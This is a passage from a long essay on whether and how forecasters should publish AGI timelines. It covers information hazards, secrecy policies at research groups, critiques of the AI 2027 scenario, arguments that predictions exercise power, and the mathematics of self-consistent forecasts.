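This warning will be difficult to judge later. Amodei gave a period and a kind of damage, but no probability, and said only that such a swarm "could" be capable of it. If the internet is still working normally in late 2027, people will have to ask how far anyone heeded him. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of several rival companies supported Amodei, but President Trump refused to slow down. Evaluators can report a dangerous swarm, but their presence alone doesn't slow AI development. If little else changes, a year without such damage will count against the warning more than it would have if companies had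 held back their most capable models.

Amodei, unlike an epidemiologist, runs one of the organisations he is warning about. That gives him better information, but he also stands to gain from how people respond, and some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. He can also do part of what he recommends without persuading anyone else. He described the evaluators as a step Anthropic would take alone, but said that slowing the whole industry depended on coordination. In November he said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed rules, which include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Since he thinks the danger comes partly from companies like his own, he owes the public an account of what Anthropic has changed as well as what others should do.

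### When the forecaster adds a remedy

The AI Futures Project went further than Amodei and wrote out its remedy year by year. Even a plan made of recommendations has to start from a prediction. In the story, according to the team's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the plan a "new warning".

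A warning that includes a remedy gives frightened readers something to do besides despair or join the race. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo meant the plan to be a minimum standard against which voters could judge politicians' proposals. The plan calls for the United States and China to publish their AI research and to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Anyone will be able to see whether they did, which makes it easier to tell whether people heeded the warning.

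But forecasters who want governments to adopt a plan have a motive to make the danger look closer than they think it is. They can show that they have resisted this motive by keeping a public record of their estimates, including changes that weaken their case. Kokotajlo pointed Lawfare to a graph of his past medians, which shows that in late 2025 he moved his date later, to 2030, before moving it earlier again. A forecaster who only wanted to create urgency would have had little reason to publish the later date.

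Forecasters who propose a remedy should also give an honest forecast of how it would turn out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He thinks the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous AI that they wrongly believed to be safe. Figures like these make it harder to win support for the plan, but people need them to compare it with the alternatives.

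In the story, governments pay everyone an income from the wealth AI creates, but Americans get more than foreigners. Of the plan's concessions to politics, this one is especially easy to mistake for an ideal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it was mostly a guess about what politicians would do, and that he would prefer equal payments in the long run.

A plan written to end the AI race could do harm even if no government adopts it, by giving some readers another reason to race. Kokotajlo reported that Richard Ngo thinks the team's writing inadvertently reinforces the idea that the United States is in a race with China. Ngo would rather reject that idea because he thinks nobody wins a race to build AI that no one can control. Kokotajlo replied that policymakers already think in terms of a race and that the team wanted to address them in those terms, but he conceded that Ngo might be right.

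A forecaster can warn people without offering a remedy, just as a doctor should tell a patient about a disease even if she can't treat it. But if the doctor recommends a treatment, she has to say how often it fails, and tell the patient if she changes her mind. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about part of Plan A. In the story, there are few important changes to American law until the deal with China, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. A government that followed the published version would wait for a deal with China before imposing regulations he now recommends imposing at once.

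## The case for holding some forecasts back

Ngo's complaint about *AI 2040* was that a plan to end the AI race could encourage it. People who favour restraint think a date alone can do the same, even when the forecaster is honest and accurate. An investor who believes a well-founded date for AGI but has thought little about the dangers may put more money into building it, leaving researchers less time to make it safe.

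The same forecast may frighten other readers into pushing for a slowdown, but they will usually act more slowly. An investor can act alone, within days of seeing a predicted date. A legislator who wants safety rules has to persuade colleagues, and a government that wants a treaty has to persuade its rivals. A forecast could therefore bring AGI closer even if it frightens as many people as it excites. Publishing is also harder to undo than waiting, because a forecaster can still publish six months later but can't make investors forget a published forecast.

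Forecasters who each decide for themselves whether to publish will also publish too often. Suppose ten people reach the same forecast, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse, and suggested that people in such a group give some weight to what the others have decided.

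### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is hard to apply to forecasts because nobody yet knows whether a predicted date for AGI is true. It seems reasonable to count a forecast as true information if it fairly states what the evidence supports. An overconfident forecast can attract just as much investment as a fair one, but the remedy is to correct it.

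Several of Bostrom's categories fit AI timelines, which he didn't discuss in the paper. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without technical details. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. The claim that AGI is achievable this decade could encourage companies in the same way. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already public. So even if the AI companies already wanted to go fast, as Kokotajlo argued, a forecast can alert investors to an idea that has been in print for years.

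The investor who hears the date but not the risks faces what Bostrom called an *ideological hazard*, in which true information misleads someone because of what else they believe or don't know. Bostrom's example is a man who has resolved to obey everything in a scripture and then learns that it includes an instruction to drink seawater. Bostrom wrote that when the problem comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more. On this reasoning, the forecaster should tell the investor about the risks as well as the date.

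More information won't always help, however, since a government that understands the dangers may still race a rival. Bostrom also described how knowing the future can undermine cooperation. Two players in a repeated game may cooperate because each wants the other's cooperation in later rounds. If they learn which round is the last, that reason disappears for the last round, then for the one before it, and so on back to the first. AI companies that share safety research because they expect to deal with one another for decades might likewise stop sharing it if they saw a credible forecast that the contest would be over in 2029. A precise date would be more dangerous here than a vague one.

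### Saying when without saying why

Some people who work on AI safety distinguish between saying that timelines are short and saying why. A company can't learn how to build AGI from a forecast that it could arrive within ten years. But if the forecaster explains that today's models will keep improving as they get bigger, the company learns where to spend its money. In the early 2020s, many companies had not yet accepted this explanation, known as the scaling hypothesis. Some people in the field believed that talk of short timelines had encouraged research on scaling, which in turn had encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. Others doubted that another blog post would persuade an executive whom OpenAI's own results had failed to convince, though neither side had measured the effect.

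Readers can't check a predicted date if the forecaster withholds the reasons for it. A forecaster can reduce this problem by explaining the public evidence in full and holding back only new technical ideas.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, adopted a strict version of this policy. In *2018 update our new research directions*, its director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy covered research, not forecasts, and in the same post Soares wrote that many of his colleagues thought short timelines at least plausible and that MIRI's staff disagreed about them.

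Soares worried that discoveries about making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He thought it very hard to predict whether MIRI's work would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes computing more reliable but no faster, so he thought publishing a discovery like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can.

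Secrecy also seemed to help the researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be released without a long review. Bostrom cites a similar finding that members of the committee that sets American interest rates seemed to voice less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts. Forecasters might also think better if they can try out embarrassing estimates in private, but this is a reason to keep drafts private, not the final forecast.

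Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. He also expected that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone else would be to discover it anyway.

In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that MIRI's decision to withhold research was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. But outsiders can't see what MIRI withheld, so they can't tell whether publishing it would have accelerated AI. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes a shift in MIRI's priorities towards policy and public outreach, which require it to explain its fears to people outside the field.

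### Cotra's request

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked readers of her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. The report forecast when AI would become "transformative", which roughly means changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

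She explained that the conclusions didn't yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. Neither reason was about speeding up AI. She wrote that many of the numbers were still in flux and that she hadn't fully incorporated the feedback. She put the whole draft online, along with a model that readers could examine, but she was trying to stop people from spreading the conclusions without the caveats.

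Cotra allowed someone to repost the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum that December, and early the next year she took public questions in *AMA Ajeya Cotra researcher at Open Phil*. More than a hundred later posts link to *Draft report on AI timelines*. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that she had originally estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. Anyone who had seen only a chart from 2020 could easily have kept citing the old median as her current view, though it was about ten years later than her new one.

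### An author who feared a rush of money

In an April 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to find the most effective ways to do good, the blogger titotal asked why people worried about AI were trying to convince the public that timelines were short. Titotal, one of the critics who found faults in *AI 2027*'s timelines model, thought an investor who believed in short timelines but didn't care about the danger would immediately "rush to invest briefcases full of cash into the AI race". Titotal also asked whether people would stop listening to forecasters whose bold predictions of short timelines turned out to be wrong.

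Ben West replied four days later. He described himself as the corresponding author of a paper the discussion might have been about, and said he had shared titotal's fear before publication but hadn't really seen it come true. He didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which he co-wrote. It had appeared less than a month earlier and reported that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months.

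West gave two reasons why investors hadn't rushed in. First, he thought hardly anyone sincerely believed in short timelines without being scared by them. Investors who say they believe in short timelines often mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years, not that an AI company will be able to impose a worldwide dictatorship. Second, he had noticed that venture capital firms that believed the revenue forecast tended to back small companies building products on existing AI models, because almost none of these firms manage enough money to invest in the big AI developers. He conceded that this might still speed up AI, but thought it quite different from funding the developers.

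West acknowledged that the people who contacted him were probably not typical investors. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and although he hadn't noticed the chipmaker Nvidia's share price jump when the paper came out, he said it was hard to be sure. He guessed that the largest investors, such as SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, would trust their own information over his. His testimony also covered less than a month, and investors may take much longer to raise and commit money. Nobody can tell from one author's experience what would have happened without the paper, and market studies are better able to detect an effect.

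West's first reason also supports much of titotal's point. An investor who expects revenue to grow a hundredfold can invest without believing that a dictatorship is possible. He has heard only the exciting half of the forecast, as titotal feared. The small companies he funds often pay the big developers to use their models, so some of his money may reach those developers anyway.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, had started the discussion with a post. She agreed with titotal and said that campaigners should convince people that AI is dangerous and needs very cautious handling, not just that superintelligence is close. She thought too many forecasters present a well-researched date and leave the audience to work out what it means. This criticism, like Bostrom's remedy for partial information, supports saying more about the danger. David Mathers replied to titotal that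 people generally handle dramatic events better if they have had time to prepare.

### Whether a better date changes any decision

The case for holding back a forecast is stronger if publishing it does little good. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people already knew enough to act. She had thought for at least two years that the danger was too great and too near, and she wanted an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. New timeline estimates made little difference to that demand. She had also seen people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 because they treated the median date as a deadline after which nothing would count.

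A simple example shows when she is right. A campaigner is choosing between two projects. The quick one does 4 units of good no matter when AGI arrives. The slow one does 10 units if AGI arrives after 2030 but only 1 if it arrives sooner. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the slow project does 10 − 9*p* units of good on average, so it is better when *p* is below two-thirds. A new forecast should therefore change the campaigner's plans if it raises her estimate of *p* from 60% to 70%, but not if it raises it from 40% to 50%.

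A commenter called tlevin thought that many people were close to such a threshold. Better timelines could help them judge whether the current American administration would make the most important decisions about AI, when donors should spend their money, and whether a student had time for graduate school. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought it mattered whether AGI was 2, 5 or 20 years away, but that finer distinctions often didn't matter and the evidence was too weak to support them.

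Elmore thought a good estimate could be useful for outreach, and she exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism. Her argument is strongest against constant small revisions, which people in the field already follow closely. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines for a wider audience, pointed out that most people outside the field had never heard the arguments for short timelines. These people have the most to learn from a forecast, but they include most investors, so a forecast that reaches them may be both the most useful and the riskiest.

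Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, described a related dilemma in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). So far he had mainly supported measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040, such as independent testing of AI systems and better monitoring of the economy. But he increasingly worried that it might come by the end of 2026 or in 2027, in which case these measures would almost certainly be inadequate. More drastic measures might then be necessary, but they might prove regrettable if he was wrong about the timing.

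One drastic option was to demonstrate to policymakers how people could misuse AI. If the misuse never happened, Clark feared, he would look like Chicken Little and officials would take less notice of later warnings. The demonstration might also give somebody the idea. Both dangers are reasons to be careful with demonstrations, but Clark didn't treat them as reasons to withhold his forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. He thought he and the AI companies should be more open about the trade-offs. He had already announced that he and Anthropic would be more forthright about how fast it was coming, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

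### Who speaks when careful forecasters stay quiet

When a forecaster withholds a date from the public, the people who worked it out still know it. Employees of AI companies, for example, can use what they know to choose investments or advise officials. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets come to value secrecy as a source of power. Axios reported that OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company that published less was protecting the public or its business.

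Secrecy also works poorly when other people can publish the same thing. In 2019 OpenAI, where Clark then worked, initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Five years later, Willison noted, anyone could train a comparable model for around $20. Withholding GPT-2 may have delayed misuse, because at first few organisations could afford to build such a model. A forecaster who withholds a date can't expect even that delay, because anyone can announce another date without spending money. Obvious attempts at suppression can make matters worse. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

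Defenders of publication point out that when careful forecasters stay quiet, investors hear mostly from people with something to sell. Willison wrote that he tends to ignore predictions from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but made an exception for Clark because of his newsletter. Investors may be less sceptical. Careful forecasts can also be less exciting. Tlevin noted that timeline models sometimes give later dates than the ones people hear from AI companies and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. A forecaster with a median of 2035 who stays silent for fear of encouraging investors may leave them with an executive's prediction of 2028.

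Restraint is easier to defend when a forecaster has a new technical idea that others could use to build AI faster. She can publish her predicted date and the public evidence for it but withhold the idea, at least until she has asked people who understand it how dangerous it is. She can also avoid pitching her forecast to investors and state the danger alongside the date. Keeping the date itself secret is much harder to justify now that company heads announce their own predictions.

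A general rule of restraint would also need someone to decide which forecasts are too dangerous to publish. Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the forum discussion, recalled that the AI safety community had once left such decisions to a small circle. Others often discouraged anyone who wasn't close to MIRI's circle from holding a big event on AI safety, because they thought a clumsy advocate could easily do damage. The circle may have been right about some of the risks, but the public had no say in who belonged to it.

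## The case that forecasts are exercises of power

The public has no say in who becomes an influential forecaster, and some critics think this matters more than whether the forecasts are accurate. In *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that relying on prediction can concentrate power and limit people's control over their own lives. Many of the predictions she discusses come from software that scores people for jobs, loans or bail, but she also regards the heads of AI companies as modern prophets. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030 at more than 10%, according to The Irish Times. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), Véliz responded that most predictions "contain veiled orders" and that people who believe them uncritically are obeying in advance.

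### Predictions about people

Véliz starts, as Merton did, by distinguishing predictions about nature from predictions about people, which can change how people act. If a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, for example, investors leave and cause the predicted trouble.

Véliz worries most about predictions that a person can't escape. Suppose a hiring algorithm rates an applicant as unemployable. If most companies use similar algorithms, they all reject her, and the algorithm looks accurate because she never finds work. Véliz (2026), in *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, compared such predictions to perfect crimes, because they leave no sign of error. No company learns how good the rejected applicant would have been.

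A forecast of AGI is easier to prove wrong than a forecast about a job applicant. If a forecaster says AGI will arrive in 2030 and it hasn't arrived by 2031, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong, although nobody can know when AGI would have arrived without it. Belief also has less effect on the outcome than it does in hiring. Companies can make an applicant unemployable just by agreeing that she is, but investors who agree that AGI is close still need researchers who can build it.

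People can also refuse to go along with a prediction. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Véliz recalled that the British government used an algorithm to predict students' grades when the pandemic stopped them from sitting their exams. Students protested in the streets and the government backed down. Véliz thinks they succeeded because the injustice was public and affected them all together, whereas rejected job applicants often don't know that an algorithm was involved. A published AI timeline is more like the exam grades, since people know about it and can dispute it.

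Sometimes a prediction even provokes people into defeating it. Before his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier, Muhammad Ali predicted that it would be no contest. Véliz writes in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that this made Frazier fight harder than ever, and he won. Her examples show that predictions about people can fulfil themselves, but they don't show how often this happens or that it is likely with AGI.

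### From influence to a veiled order

Véliz's stronger claim, that predictions are often commands, relies on the theory of speech acts. The philosopher J. L. Austin developed that theory in his 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words*. He pointed out that people do many things by speaking besides describing the world. A registrar who pronounces a couple married, for example, creates the marriage by saying so.

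Austin distinguished between what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning or promising, and the effects she has *by* saying it, such as persuading or alarming someone. *Speech act*, an encyclopedia article, explains that philosophers call the first an illocutionary act and the second a perlocutionary act. The same words can be used for different acts. "There is a bull in the field", one of Austin's examples, may be a warning or just a remark about the scenery. A speaker can also perform one act by way of another, as when a dinner guest requests the salt by asking whether you can pass it.

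Véliz thinks many predictions indirectly tell people what to do. She told McBrien that if she says it will rain tomorrow, she is really telling him to take an umbrella. An executive who says that everybody will soon use AI for everything is likewise telling people to buy it.

She doesn't spell out every step from influence to command, but her argument seems to go like this. The speaker knows that a prediction changes what people do, and wants a particular change. Listeners treat the speaker as an authority and take the prediction for a fact, so they adapt to the predicted future without asking whether they want it. The speaker has then used that authority to get people to do what the speaker wants, much as someone giving an order does, but the order is veiled because the listeners think they are only adapting to facts.

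The first step doesn't show that a forecast is much like an order. A gale forecast may keep fishing boats in harbour, but a captain who sails anyway hasn't disobeyed the forecaster. A forecast succeeds by matching what happens, so the forecaster was wrong if the gale never comes. A sergeant's order succeeds when soldiers carry it out, but it isn't wrong just because one of them ignores it.

Whether a forecast is an exercise of power therefore depends mostly on the speaker's authority and aims. Suppose a manager tells her staff, "By December everyone here will be using AI to write code." Her staff know that they had better start. If an outside analyst says the same about the company, it is only a forecast. An executive addressing the public falls in between. He can't punish people who ignore his prediction but may profit from those who act on it, so it is closer to an advertisement than to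 an order.

Executives also predict things that their own companies are working to bring about. In an Oxford podcast, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), Véliz borrowed a comparison from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. If a murderer says that his victim will be dead tomorrow, one should rescue the victim rather than debate whether the prediction is accurate. An AI executive who says that AGI will arrive by 2028 is likewise partly announcing what he intends to do. The public therefore has reason to ask whether to let him try, as well as how likely he is to succeed.

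*AI 2027* is much harder to read as an order, because it isn't clear what the order would be. An investor may take the forecast as a reason to buy shares in chipmakers, and a campaigner as a reason to march against them. But a forecaster can have power without giving orders, as Véliz's own story about King Louis XI of France shows. Louis meant to have his astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live. Without telling the king to do anything, the astrologer had changed what the king thought would follow from killing him.

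Véliz acknowledges this kind of power too. In a passage of her book quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), she says that even sincere predictions can create political currents that change the world. This claim is more plausible than the one about commands, and it covers Kokotajlo as well as the executives. It also explains why a prediction can be harder to resist than an order. We tend to argue about whether a prediction is accurate rather than ask what right someone has to make it, as we would with an order.

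### Whether there are facts about the future

Véliz also argues that a prediction can never be a fact, because facts concern the present and the past, and the future doesn't exist yet. Martin Cohen, reviewing the book for The Philosopher, took this to mean that statements about the future are neither true nor false. He objected that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. The arithmetic example is weak because its truth doesn't depend on what happens tomorrow. The sunrise is a better counterexample, though Véliz could call it an extremely safe guess.

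Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about whether people can be free to shape the future if there are already facts about it. Aristotle asked whether it could be true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is, the admirals seem to have no choice about fighting. A common answer is that the statement is true only because the admirals will choose to fight, so its truth doesn't force them to.

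But forecasters don't need to settle the question, because some forecasts can be better than others even if people have yet to decide the future. Before someone rolls a fair die, there may be no fact about which number will come up, yet a forecaster who gives a six a one-in-six chance is better informed than one who gives it a one-in-two chance. Véliz accepts this in practice, since she approves of forecasts about whole populations for purposes such as public health.

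She also compares forecasts of AI disaster in her book, according to The Irish Times. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, a group of 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Véliz judged the superforecasters "probably closer to an accurate prediction", which makes sense only if some forecasts can be more accurate than others.

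She concluded that the estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless". But some of the variation comes from differences in the questions. An AI that killed most people in 2150 would count towards the first estimate but not the second, which had an earlier deadline and required everyone to die. Much of the gap is probably real disagreement, which is a good reason not to trust any single figure very far, though some figures may still be more informative than others.

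### Huang's criticism of *AI 2027*

Saffron Huang, who studies the social effects of AI at Anthropic, criticised *AI 2027* online soon after it came out, and expanded on her criticism in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica of the newsletter Reboot. Huang thought that trying to predict AI's effects accurately made good outcomes less likely. *AI 2027* stressed its authors' research and forecasting credentials, then presented its conclusions as a single smooth story. She thought this would make the events look almost inevitable to people who hadn't thought much about AI, and was meant to.

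Huang also thought the story hid its assumptions. The team had published research alongside it, but she found it hard to tell which claims rested on which research. In one chart, the team drew a single line while saying that their uncertainty was very large. Huang asked why they had chosen that line if many others were possible, since readers would fix on it. She doubted some of the assumptions about people, too. In the story, AI safety researchers hand their work over to AIs without enough checks, although they are the people who most fear that AIs can't be trusted.

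The story's decisive choice is a committee vote on whether to slow down, and Huang noted that the survival of humanity depends on whether the vote is 6–4 or 4–6. But almost no reader will sit on such a committee. Even Huang, who works on AI for a living, found nothing in the story that helped her decide what to do, and a friend of hers in AI safety found it depressing. One friend's reaction is weak evidence about readers in general, and Lifland knew of people who had entered the field because of the scenario.

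The weakest part of her criticism is the accusation that the authors meant to make the future look inevitable. They wanted readers to help prevent the disaster, and readers who think it inevitable won't bother. But a forecaster can give readers a false impression without intending to, and a disclaimer in a footnote may not correct it. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news that people sometimes thought the team was more confident than it was, though he thought most didn't.

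Huang said that Kokotajlo replied to her post and doubted that the scenario would have much influence, as he also told Sun. By her account, the team planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately.

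Huang found much of this reasonable, but thought he probably underrated his influence. The scenario's huge readership suggests she was right about its reach, though not necessarily about its effect on events. She also asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast together with its recommendations, which came out in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* appeared was 2028, so waiting a year would have used up roughly a third of the time he thought was left. But the team could have included a page of provisional recommendations in April 2025, which would have given frightened readers something to discuss besides the date.

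### Showing people their choices

If forecasters have power over which futures people prepare for, they owe those people more than an honest prediction of when something will happen. Huang wanted them to explain what drives AI progress and where someone could change its direction. A single probability leaves this out, even when the forecaster reports it honestly.

Two forecasters could both put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 44% but disagree about whether a strict licensing law would change it. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that Congress will pass such a law, and that it would cut the chance of AGI by then from 50% to 20%. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. The second thinks the chance is 44% with or without the law. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know which forecaster is right. If the forecasters publish only their overall figures, the legislator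 won't notice that they disagree.

A story that follows only one path can hide the same information. Jessica suggested letting readers choose between paths, or grouping possible outcomes by the actions that would lead to them. Huang pointed out that war game players see the results of their own decisions, while readers of a story based on those games don't. Neither thought a bare number would be better. Jessica said that a long scenario at least gives a path to the outcome, which a yes-or-no prediction market doesn't.

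Sun defended scenarios more warmly, though she too doubted many of the predictions in *AI 2027*. Jessica had compared it to a climate scientist writing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and leaving it at that. Sun answered that she loved the novel and that plenty of other people were already writing policy reports. She thought unfamiliar forms of writing could shock people into considering more possibilities. She also admired the authors for giving dates, since people would mock them for their mistakes, and she took it as a sign that they believed what they wrote. She thought a popular forecast might provoke others to write something more rigorous even if it turned out to be wrong.

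To counter the dominance of one story, she planned a workshop where people from different backgrounds would write their own scenarios, including narrower ones about jobs alone or about the United States and China. Kokotajlo described a similar exercise in which people wrote for three hours and then taped their scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. Visitors could walk along the wall and see how much the writers disagreed.

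Online, though, a reader who comes across a famous scenario may never look for the others, so forecasters with a large audience shouldn't leave the alternatives to less well-known writers. They can include one or two seriously different futures themselves and say how likely they think each one is. *AI 2027* partly did this with its two endings, but they share the same story until late 2027. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was working on two more, which would branch off earlier. Earlier branches would show readers decisions that people could still influence.

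Véliz goes further and asks who chose the question. She doesn't want technology companies to set the agenda, and would rather discuss what the AI race is for than who will win it. She wants AI that uses less energy and doesn't make things up or spy on people, rather than a slowdown. Someone who asks only when AGI will arrive can easily overlook the possibility of building a different kind of AI.

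The wording of a question can also determine what counts as an answer. Huang's example is a Metaculus forecast of whether machines will match humans by 2040. The question defines a match as AI doing as well as three graduate students from leading universities on exams in physics, mathematics and computer science. Huang objected that these subjects are a small part of human intelligence, and that a "yes" might show only that AI is well suited to exams. A forecaster has to choose some definition, but she can explain why she chose it and what it leaves out.

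### Warnings, bans and silence

If Kokotajlo's forecast is a veiled order, he hopes people will disobey it. The same is true of any sincere warning of the kind Jonas defended, and this is the main reason to reject the idea that forecasts in general are commands.

Véliz still thinks warnings about AI do harm. She told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts raises the risk, because frightened people freeze or hand over power to whoever promises to keep them safe. This could well happen, though she cited no evidence that forecasts about AI have had this effect. One way to judge a warning is to ask who would gain power if everyone heeded it. An executive who says that AI is terrifying and that only his company can control it would gain a great deal. *AI 2040: Plan A*, with its inspectors and published research, would instead shift power from the companies to governments, which readers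 may or may not consider an improvement.

Stopping people from making predictions also gives someone power, and a ruler who can forbid unwelcome predictions and publish welcome ones is more powerful than any astrologer. Véliz mentions that Roman authorities sometimes banned prophecies of the emperor's death because these tended to get the emperor murdered, and she uses the bans to ask whether there are things we shouldn't predict. But the bans also protected emperors from their opponents. Augustus published his own horoscope to make his rule look legitimate, according to SuperSummary's *Prophecy*, a guide to Véliz's book.

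Forecasters who stay silent also shape the future. In the Oxford podcast, Véliz said that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going, and that we should prefer those who admit they don't know. But she also said that we are "very far away" from AI that is much smarter than people. That is a forecast too, and it gives legislators who believe it a reason to delay regulating AI, which would suit any company that doesn't want to be regulated. Cohen accused her of imposing a kind of prediction of her own when she urges readers to write the best lives they can. That is advice, but his complaint does fit her remark about AI.

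Véliz recommends preparing for the future instead of trying to predict it. Her example is aeroplanes, which engineers build to withstand shocks that nobody can foresee individually. When McBrien asked why people couldn't do both, Véliz said that she encouraged them to, and that she couldn't live without her weather app. Engineers also do both. They can't know when an aeroplane will hit turbulence, but they must estimate how violent it could be before deciding how strong to make the wings. A government preparing for advanced AI needs a rough idea of when it might arrive, if only to decide whether training more inspectors is urgent or can wait until the 2030s.

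## Whether a forecast can stay honest and accurate when it moves the outcome

A forecast about AGI may change when AGI arrives if it leads a government to prepare, whereas an engineer's estimate of turbulence doesn't change the weather. To be accurate, the AGI forecaster therefore also has to predict how people will react to the forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made accurate forecasting hopeless.

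### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 reply

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast defeats itself. His argument also applies to a forecast that allows for people's reactions, because people then react to the corrected forecast. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who takes the train to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty. If Holmes expects Moriarty to follow him to Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover.

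In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises gave an example closer to an AI timeline. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before then, so the boom ends early.

Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern in 1954, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because nobody hears them, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or rally them to the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, all three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

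Let *f* be the published probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and *q* the probability once people have reacted. Suppose a higher forecast leads governments to regulate more strictly, so that

*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*f*

If a forecaster publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. If she publishes 32%, governments relax and the chance rises to about 61%. Her forecast is self-consistent only if the resulting chance, *q*, equals the chance she publishes, *f*. Setting *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f* gives 1.6*f* = 0.8, so *f* = 0.5, and a published forecast of 50% is accurate.

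A graph shows why this works for any continuous reaction. The graph is a square with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reaction curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at least once, at what mathematicians call a fixed point.

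Finding the fixed point can be difficult. In the example, a forecaster who kept correcting herself would publish 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, closing in on 50%. But if people reacted more strongly, so that *q* = 1 − *f*, she would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would still be correct. She also can't observe *q* after each attempt, because AGI will arrive only once, so she has to estimate in advance how people will react.

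A self-consistent forecast is not always worth having, either. Suppose that in Mises's example people always sell a month before the predicted crash, and their selling causes it. Then the only self-consistent forecast is that the crash is happening now, and publishing it would cause the crash immediately.

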